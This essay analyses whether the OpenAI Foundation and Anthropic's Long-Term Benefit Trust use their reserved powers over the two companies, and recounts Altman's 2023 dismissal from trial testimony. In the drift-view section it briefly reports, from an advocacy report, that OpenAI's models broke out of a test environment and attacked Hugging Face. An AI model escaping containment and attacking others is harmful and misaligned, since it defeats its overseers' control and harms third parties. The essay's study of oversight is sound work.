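# Do the Nonprofit and Trust Overseers of AI Developers Use Their Powers?

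## What reserved powers are and what counts as using one

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are leading AI developers, and both answer in part to a body outside the company. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that has built and sold OpenAI's models since October 2025. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Both arrangements are based on the view that AI could do enormous good or harm, so the people who stand to profit from it should not be the only ones deciding how it develops.

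A reserved power is a right over a company that its charter, a contract or a trust deed keeps for an outside body, called the holder. Examples are the right to appoint directors and the right to approve a merger. Whether a holder uses its powers depends a good deal on what counts as use, which in turn depends on how control of a company ordinarily works.

### Control by default, and how a reserved power changes it

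Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's default rules, stockholders elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and oversees the company. The chief executive and the other managers hire the staff and run the business. Stockholders also vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, but they don't give managers orders. A stockholder who dislikes a product can vote against the directors or sell the shares.

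Anthropic's 2023 post introducing the Trust lists what keeps directors loyal to stockholders under this default. Only stockholders can vote directors in and out or sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties (the legal duties of care and loyalty), and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Legal scholars have long argued over whether directors may put customers or the public first. Anthropic leaves that argument aside because it thinks all of these mechanisms push directors towards stockholders' financial interests whichever side is right. Anthropic had a structure to promote, but its account of the default is fairly standard.

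A reserved power changes who elects directors, who removes them, or whose consent the company needs before it acts. For elections, the charter creates a special class of share whose holder alone fills certain board seats. Removal matters as much as election, because a director whom the holder can't remove can ignore the holder until the term ends. A consent right prevents the company from taking certain actions, such as merging or rewriting its charter, unless the holder agrees.

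Notice is much weaker than consent, though the two are easy to confuse. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trustees receive advance notice of certain key actions by Anthropic's board. All three worked on the design of the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a blogger who read the company's charter before its share offering, gives two examples of such actions, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. Trustees who object after receiving notice can't forbid the deal themselves and have to work through the directors they elect.

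The Trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the company's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Even well-chosen directors can decide against the wishes of whoever elected them, because they owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement.

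### The public benefit corporation, the nonprofit parent and the purpose trust

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists three things its board must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

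In 2023 Anthropic said that Delaware law permits this balancing; in the S-1 it said that the law requires it. The difference matters less than it might seem, because neither wording specifies how much weight the public gets, and the PBC form does not make directors accountable to anyone new. Anthropic itself criticized this lack of accountability and gave it as the reason for adding the Trust. PBC status alone therefore creates no reserved power and no holder of one; it gives directors room to act for the public, but stockholders still choose the directors.

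A nonprofit parent can hold reserved powers over a for-profit company. A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, so nobody can buy it or use shares to vote out its board, and its directors usually pick their own successors. They must pursue its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they stray from it. When the nonprofit has the right to appoint the company's board, people whom investors did not choose have the final say over who directs the business. The OpenAI Foundation has this right through a special class of shares, Class N.

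The Trust is a purpose trust, a less familiar form that a Delaware statute allows. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees manage it badly. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, and its important property is its Class T stock, which carries the right to elect directors. Because the Trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce it. Morley and colleagues report that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This is slightly strange, because it lets the company and its investors sue the trustees who help oversee the company. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public.

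Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital, and in this respect the Trust closely resembles a nonprofit parent.

### Owning a stake and holding control

In an ordinary company, each share carries both a claim on the profits and a vote. Anthropic has almost completely separated the two. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. The Trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors but has no claim on that value.

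Another single share, Class F, belongs to Founder LLC, through which Anthropic's seven co-founders vote together. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and it too has no economic rights. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the holders of Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, have the other 49.9%. Selling more Class A stock doesn't dilute the founders' majority. The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists holdings for the seven that total about 1.7 billion shares, counting some options, or very roughly an eighth of the company.

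Amazon and Google, by contrast, each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that both receive Anthropic's Class N shares, which have economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. These shares are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules to the Trust's power over the board, although the Trust has no economic stake in the company.

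The OpenAI Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI Group PBC as well as the right to appoint its board, so a decision that costs the company money also costs the Foundation money. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no personal financial interest in Anthropic's share price.

### Five grades of use

A holder uses a reserved power when it does something that only the power enables it to do. Anthropic describes the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. Advising doesn't count as using a power, because anyone can offer a company advice and the company can decline it. Receiving a notice doesn't count either, until the holder acts on it.

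What remains runs from mild to drastic:

1. Routine appointment of directors. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board.
2. Asking for information. A trustee asks Anthropic for its catastrophic-risk test results before a new model goes on sale.
3. Delaying a decision or attaching conditions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety, orders a release to wait until engineers have fixed a flaw.
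4. Consenting to or refusing a structural change. In 2025 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit approved the restructuring that created OpenAI Group PBC.
5. Removing directors or the chief executive. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within days.

The trustee's request and the committee's order are invented illustrations; the other three events happened.

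The powers are ordered by how far using them sets the holder against management and how hard the act is to reverse. Appointments come up routinely as terms end and directors leave. A request for information takes little effort, though a contract can oblige the company to answer it. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's trustees can ask for anything "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose, and that the company can refuse only for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding plainly disproportionate expense. A delay sets the company back by weeks and may lose it a lead over a rival. A structural change is close to permanent once lawyers have carried it out. Removal is a direct fight over who runs the company, and it gives the losing side reason to fight back.

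The grades do not rank actions by importance. Appointing four well-chosen directors may do more over ten years than refusing one merger. The label also does not settle every case. An appointment that management fought is hardly routine, and a holder that threatens removal to get a release postponed has in effect imposed a condition, even if no vote takes place.

### Reading a power that nobody uses

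There are at least four possible reasons why a holder might go five years without refusing anything or removing anyone. The holder may have reviewed each decision and agreed with management. It may not have known that there was anything to object to. It may have objected but been unable to act, because the power was too narrow, because using it would have wrecked the company, or because others could have taken the power away. Or managers may have dropped plans that they expected the holder to block, so that nothing objectionable reached it.

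The power is working perfectly in the last case and not at all where the holder was ignorant or helpless, but an outsider sees the same empty record. A count of refusals is therefore weak evidence by itself, especially where the designers meant intervention to be rare. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the structure existed for extreme events. A year without intervention could mean that the design worked as planned or that the trustees weren't paying attention.

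One vacancy shows the difficulty. The director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 from a seat that the Trust fills, and loops found it still empty on 7 October. His departure left six directors, three of them chosen by the Trust, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. The trustees may have been searching carefully, they and the company may have been unable to agree on a name, or nobody may have felt any urgency, and the vacancy alone doesn't show which.

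Better evidence has to come from inside the organization. Minutes are the best way to tell whether the holder of a power agreed to a release or didn't know about it. If they show that the holder received the test results, heard the case against the release and gave reasons for letting it go ahead, the holder agreed. If they first mention the release after it happened, the holder didn't know. But the people whose conduct is in question usually approve the minutes, so testimony under oath is a useful check. Testimony is also probably the only good evidence that a holder was unable to act, because a trustee who gave up after a lawyer's warning or an investor's phone call is unlikely to have put that in writing.

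The governing documents also affect whether overseers are able to act. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In October 2026 loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. thezvi, after reading the S-1, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Trustees who believe that will hesitate before a confrontation, and observers would be unable to tell their restraint from contentment.

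Obedience in advance is the hardest explanation to establish, and the one companies have most reason to offer. Good evidence would be a decision that cost the company real money, such as postponing a launch or turning down a contract, together with documents from the time in which managers give the holder's likely reaction as a reason. Restraint that costs the company little money proves nothing. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but prospectuses list many things that might happen, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic has done this. The documents are needed because managers may also give up revenue out of fear of lawsuits or bad press, or because they believe in the mission themselves. In a filing quoted by KSL, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and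 if that is true, they might have made the same sacrifice without the Trust.

As of November 2026, the main powers at the two companies lie as follows.

| Power | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elect directors | OpenAI Foundation, through Class N stock | The Trust elects four of seven, through Class T stock; Founder LLC's 50.1% vote decides the other three |
| Remove directors | OpenAI Foundation | The Trust, for the directors in its four seats |
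| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Halt a model release on safety grounds | The SSC, as well as the company's board and management | The company's board and management; the Trust only through its choice of directors |
| Approve a merger or charter change | The board, then the stockholders | The board, then the stockholders, with 50.1% of the general vote in Founder LLC's hands |

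## Three answers to the question and the best case for each

OpenAI, Anthropic and the lawyers who designed the Trust say the reserved powers are real and the holders use them (the designers' view). Critics such as Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubt that the powers can withstand pressure from investors, management and staff with equity (the drift view). One could also reject the test altogether, because a sound controlling owner seldom acts and rare use therefore proves little (the quiet-owner view).

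### The designers' view

The designers start from a conflict that comes up with every new model. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, saw a clear economic advantage in having the best model on the market for longer, but also thought that longer testing before launch would let safety researchers be more confident the model was safe. Someone has to decide when to stop testing, and directors elected by stockholders have a reason to stop early.

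The argument for the Trust has four premises. Directors tend to favor whoever can elect and remove them. Trustees with no money in the company will pick directors who take the mission seriously. A majority of the board can direct the company and even replace its chief executive. Finally, managers can't take away the trustees' power on their own. If all four are true, the trustees influence every large decision without making any of them. That is how Anthropic could present the Trust as important and still expect the board to make what Time quotes as "the decisions of consequence".

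The designers phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. Time, which reviewed Anthropic's incorporation documents, found that the Trust elected one of five directors in the spring of 2024, with a second seat due that July and a third in November. The lawyers also arranged for the Trust to become harder to change. Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend it: the trustees and stockholders can agree on a change; the trustees and directors could agree on one until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board; or a supermajority of stockholders can act alone, though the supermajority required grows over time. So stockholders could most easily correct a bad design while the company's models were weak, and they will find it hardest to abolish the Trust once the models are powerful. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic sees the Trust as a "modest experiment", and this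 seems a sensible way to run it.

Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of its founders have left and their special share is gone, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), as carried by The Standard of Hong Kong. Staggered terms make it hard to replace the whole board at one election.

The OpenAI Foundation has a financial stake in the company it oversees. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, puts the value of the Foundation's equity at close to $200 billion. OpenAI therefore relies on a rule in the charter of OpenAI Group PBC, which requires directors to decide safety and security matters on the mission alone, without considering stockholders' financial interests. Besides its power over directors, the Foundation can veto some major changes, because the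 company needs its written approval, as well as the usual votes of directors and stockholders, to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, or create new stock that votes on directors. As for whether oversight powers are used, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice and had met no pushback.

In Anthropic's case, the weak premise is about whom the trustees will pick. Trustees with no financial stake have less reason to favour profit, but they don't thereby gain a reason to resist it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, observe that a company can't give overseers incentives to pursue a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. A trustee who chooses a timid director loses nothing. The law doesn't provide an incentive either. Israel told Time that PBC status gives the board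 "a flexibility, not a mandate", and he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission. OpenAI's charter does contain a mandate, but directors still apply it to themselves, and a director who wants an early launch can usually find a safety argument for one, such as that a rival's model would be worse.

Anthropic also gave its investors an assurance that fits badly with the argument. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. A spokesperson offered similar reassurance in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying that the Trust can't dismiss employees. But the directors it elects could do so once they form a majority. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she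 could imagine a repeat. If a repeat is impossible, then a majority of the board can't direct the company, and the trustees have much less influence than the designers claim. Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic's checks and balances make such an episode "much harder" is easier to defend.

### The drift view

Before he wrote about AI, Tallarita had studied why directors are loyal to shareholders. In a 2020 article that Fried and Reiter summarize, he and Lucian Bebchuk, also of Harvard, attributed that loyalty to who appoints directors and how companies pay them. Anthropic gave much the same explanation in 2023.

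The designers of the Trust accept most of this and conclude that someone else should elect the directors. Tallarita (2023) doubts that this is enough. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, written weeks after Altman's dismissal, he argues that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need enormous amounts of cash. Changing who elects the board doesn't change who has that cash or what they want in return.

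Gad Weiss, whose work Fried and Reiter cite, describes three sources of pressure on the overseers. Venture investors usually provide money in stages and can ask a company to give safety less priority before they provide the next stage. Large technology companies that supply a developer can use that relationship in the same way, and a founder the company depends on can resist. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, adds employees with equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Even if a charter stops stockholders from voting out the overseers, employees can still leave for a competitor when an overseer's decision threatens the value of their shares. The chapter concludes that drift towards profit may be inevitable.

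The full argument is that a leading AI developer can't keep up without outside money and scarce staff. The people who provide these can withhold them, and most care a good deal about financial return. Overseers have only their legal rights to counter this pressure, and using those rights aggressively would drive away the money and the staff. So when pursuing the mission would cost a lot of money, overseers give way or learn not to press. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or acting in bad faith. "Drift" is a good name for it because each concession can look reasonable by itself.

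Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman when they were directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, later reached a similar conclusion. In an article that Time quotes, they wrote that self-regulation without external oversight would be unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profits. They had seen that pressure firsthand, but they also had a motive to blame it rather than their own handling of the dismissal.

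The sums have grown much larger since then. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion piece published shortly after the November 2026 listing, estimates that each of Anthropic's seven founders is worth about $20 billion and that the company had just raised more than $80 billion. It argues that even founders who sincerely want safe AI have a huge interest in the company's growth. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come if benefiting the public becomes costly. Much of the record so far does not provide that test, because it covers cases in which benefiting the public cost little.

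Tallarita's remedy is public regulation. He argues that once an AI system is uncontrollable, it is too late for even a safety-minded board to shut it down, so no invention in corporate governance can replace governments in the long run (Hinks, 2023, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*). In a later podcast about Anthropic's S-1, Tallarita and the host, Kevin Frazier, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

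Not For Private Gain makes a narrower case that one overseer seems poorly equipped for its job. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it accepted conditions, known as the restructuring agreements, from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These left the nonprofit in control of safety and security decisions, though it gave up some power elsewhere. Controlling them takes people with time, information and some independence from the company. According to the report, the SSC consists entirely of part-time board members, and there is no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sits on the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The two groups read this as a sign that OpenAI's own leaders don't think of the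 nonprofit as an overseer. Their most serious example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Much of this is inferred from a lack of public information. The agreement under which OpenAI Group PBC provides staff and resources to the nonprofit isn't public, so the staff who seem to be missing may exist but not have been announced. The two groups acknowledge that they don't know whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the models. Doing nothing after hearing about them would be a much worse failure than not being informed, and would considerably strengthen the case for drift.

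Tallarita's broader argument has trouble with overseers who do fight. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies in which self-appointed guardians of a mission can override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. At two of the three, the guardians took drastic action. OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence, although its owner, Unilever, objected. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may do too much as well as too little. (Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.)

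The overseers lost both fights, however. Altman came back, and Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. Supporters of the drift view can therefore cite these cases too, as evidence that resistance fails. But a theory that counts both quiet and defeated overseers in its favour risks fitting any outcome. The obvious evidence against it would be an overseer that successfully imposes a decision that costs its company serious money, over the objections of investors or management.

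Also, not everyone with equity necessarily wants as much profit as possible. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They still have a reason to care about the share price, since a higher price means more to give away, but the pledge weakens their personal motive for profit.

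Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA takes a position between the designers and their critics. In an abstract carried by LexBlog, he argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware wrote its PBC statute for profit-making companies that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI was a mission-driven organization that wanted to make profit legitimate. Goldblatt thinks several of the statute's protections misfire as a result. If he is right, a holder of such powers could use them regularly and still do little good, because it would rarely be using them in dangerous situations.

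### The quiet-owner view

Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a model with a known flaw but expect the SSC to stop them, so they fix the flaw first. The committee then approves the release, and the record shows one more approval. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their behaviour to what they expect a powerful person to do, so that person doesn't have to do it.

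Suppose managers gain G if a plan goes ahead and lose C, through delay and embarrassment, if the holder refuses it. If the probability of refusal is p, submitting the plan is worthwhile when (1 − p)G > pC, or p < G/(G + C). If G is three times C, managers will submit the plan unless the chance of refusal is above three in four.

If there are ten such plans, the strictest holder and the most lenient one will both end up with no refusals. A holder who never refuses will receive all ten and approve them. A holder who would refuse nine times out of ten will receive none. A holder who refuses half the time will receive all ten and turn down about five.

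However, an empty record is a sign of deterrence only if refusals harm managers or if managers can sound out the holder privately beforehand. If a refusal does them almost no harm, they will submit nearly every plan on the chance that it gets through, and a strict holder will refuse many of them. Managers will also sometimes misjudge what the holder will accept, especially when the committee and the technology are new. We should therefore expect even a feared holder to refuse something now and then, so deterrence explains rare use better than no use at all.

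Ben & Jerry's shows how misleading a lack of public conflict can be. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter report that for about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts privately. Someone looking at the public record in 2020 might have concluded that the directors' role was ceremonial, but events within a year would have shown otherwise.

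A separate argument holds that an owner should stay out of operations even when it could help. An owner who helps make a decision shares the blame for it and will find it harder to judge the managers afterwards. Part-time trustees will nearly always know less about a model than the people who built it. They can do more good by choosing a capable board, watching the results and replacing directors who fail. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* compares the OpenAI Foundation to the European foundations that control Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg. Those foundations pursue charitable goals and may receive money from the businesses, which concentrate on competing. On this view, Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization reflects an ordinary division of labour and is not an admission of neglect.

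The comparison is weaker than it looks. Fried and Reiter point out that the bodies controlling Novo Nordisk and Hershey have missions that fit well with what investors want, so a severe conflict is unlikely. Other companies controlled by mission-driven bodies, such as Bosch and Patagonia, have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission. An owner that gains when its company sells more medicine or chocolate rarely has a reason to object. The Trust and the Foundation exist for the occasions when a profitable decision would be bad for the public. If such occasions come up often, as the founders of both companies have said they might, an owner that never objects needs more explaining than it would at Novo Nordisk or Hershey.

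Distance from operations is also hard to define at an AI company, because releasing a new model is an ordinary commercial decision that may also be the most dangerous thing the company does all year. OpenAI's restructuring agreements reflect this by giving the SSC a say over individual releases. An owner who left all releases to management for the sake of good governance would give up the decisions it was there to check.

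Anticipated reactions also depend on managers believing that the holder would use its power and that the result would last. Altman's return within days gave every later chief executive a reason to doubt that it would last. Trustees can anticipate reactions too. Fried and Reiter use the term "kill switch" for the power of a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders to end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. In their shorter account, they expect that power to deter the trustees from acting as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Stockholders wouldn't need to use it. So if a trust can be powerful without acting, stockholders can be too, and if the trustees are already adjusting to the stockholders, managers have less reason to adjust to the trustees.

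### Six points on which the views part

All three views fit the record from calm periods fairly well. They lead to different expectations on six more specific points, and there is evidence on each.

1. Whether a dismissal can hold. On the drift view, a board that removes a popular chief executive will lose, because staff and investors can threaten to take the company's value elsewhere. The designers have to show that the outcome in 2023 came from mistakes or from features of OpenAI that a better structure could avoid. For the quiet-owner view, the lasting damage is to the threat itself, since managers who think a dismissal will fail have little reason to fear one.

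2. Who decides structural change. A company that finds a reserved power inconvenient can try to rewrite it instead of defying it. The holder's formal consent settles very little, because a holder under pressure consents too. What matters is whether the terms improved between the first proposal and the last, and whether the holder or somebody else, such as a state official, obtained the improvement.

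3. Whether the holder acts between crises. The designers expect a steady run of appointments, questions and occasional delays. Critics would reply that these are cheap. Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is evidence for the designers, but how much it is worth depends on how long the delays lasted, what they cost and whether management would have waited anyway.

4. Whether the holder is independent and informed. Each view needs an answer to this. Trustees who share management's outlook will choose directors whom management would have chosen. A holder who doesn't know what is going on can't deter anyone, because managers can expect it to miss the problem. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes Anthropic's trustees as independent of management and investors, but also reports that one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August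 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer. This doesn't show that he was partial as a trustee. It does show that a trustee can have a future employer among the people he oversees.

5. What other controlling owners do. If shareholders and foundations with undisputed control also go years without overruling management, then inactivity at OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of anything. If they regularly replace chief executives and block deals, the quiet-owner view loses its main support. The most useful comparisons are with owners whose purposes sometimes conflict with profit, and there are few of those.

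6. Who can compel a passive holder. The designers can point to the attorneys general in OpenAI's case. In Anthropic's, the right to enforce the trust agreement lies with the company and some of its stockholders, the parties most likely to benefit if the trustees do nothing. This gap is awkward for the designers and worse for anyone who defends quiet ownership. Patience is good advice to an overseer only if somebody else can recognize neglect and has both the legal right and a reason to go to court over it.

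## Whether a dismissal can hold: OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and on 21 November it agreed to take him back. No other overseer of a leading AI developer is publicly known to have removed a chief executive.

Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Lawyers took depositions in 2025 and the case went to trial in spring 2026, so most of the main participants have now described these events under oath. Several of them had fought each other in 2023, and some still had money in the company, so they weren't neutral witnesses.

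### The board and its reasons

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, which was then a capped-profit company that limited investors' returns. Three of the six directors worked there: Altman, the board's chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who had no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University.

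Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. (In Time's 2024 account, only three directors were behind the dismissal.) If Altman and Brockman had voted against it, the independent directors could not have won without Sutskever. He had been considering the move for at least a year. In his October 2025 deposition, which a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that dismissing Altman hadn't been feasible earlier. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a series of departures brought about.

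OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. It also said that Brockman would stop chairing the board but keep his job, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive.

The directors later gave examples in testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage, this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company was doing. She said the dismissal came from a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one act. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was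 telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he wasn't trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Sutskever set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which he wrote at the request of one or more of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo. In it he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. She later gave similar evidence herself, testifying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says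 Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Sutskever had checked very little of this. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety review before release. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon, and in 2025 he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. The memo suggested several other people the board might talk to, but he didn't recall discussing this with the other directors. He testified that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but that he now understood "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

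So the directors had a plausible complaint, supported by two of the company's most senior people, but no findings they could have shown a sceptical investor.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built supercomputers for it, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have called him beforehand, and he described the board's conduct as "amateur city". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* also reports that he could get no clear answers from directors afterwards. Brockman quit on the Friday, and by that evening three more people had reportedly left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE, *AI coup*, 2023).

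Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner said it would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it even more directly. He thought she was definitely wrong in this case, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

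On the Saturday or Sunday the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had made the first approach, but The Information's headline was *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call with the directors. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more favourable, Toner most of all. According to the summary in Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, Toner testified that she considered the merger one of the difficult options available while the whole executive team was threatening to resign. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever couldn't identify.

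Murati was interim chief executive for two days. In texts from that weekend, quoted in The Verge Today (2026), she told Altman that the directors had explained their reasons to her and were convinced of them. She also wrote that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

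On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and Nadella offered jobs to every OpenAI employee. Nadella later testified at trial that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had already done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ them, The American Bazaar reports. He said he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

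More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Many of them had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion on paper, and before the dismissal the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at about that valuation. The sale would fall through if the company collapsed. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (reported by Sarkari Forms).

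By Tuesday evening Altman was discussing terms with Microsoft's executives by text message. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes the thread, which the court released with most of the names restored. Altman proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. He would return as chief executive but without a board seat. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers too "mercurial". Altman didn't like the arrangement either, but he wanted to save the company, and he asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept it.

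They also discussed candidates for later seats. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Nadella pointed out that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both points are true, but the board would have found it hard to ignore him because OpenAI's staff were about to leave for Microsoft.

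Altman returned on roughly the terms he had proposed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The old directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on the board and helped choose what came next. Altman regained his seat less than four months later.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

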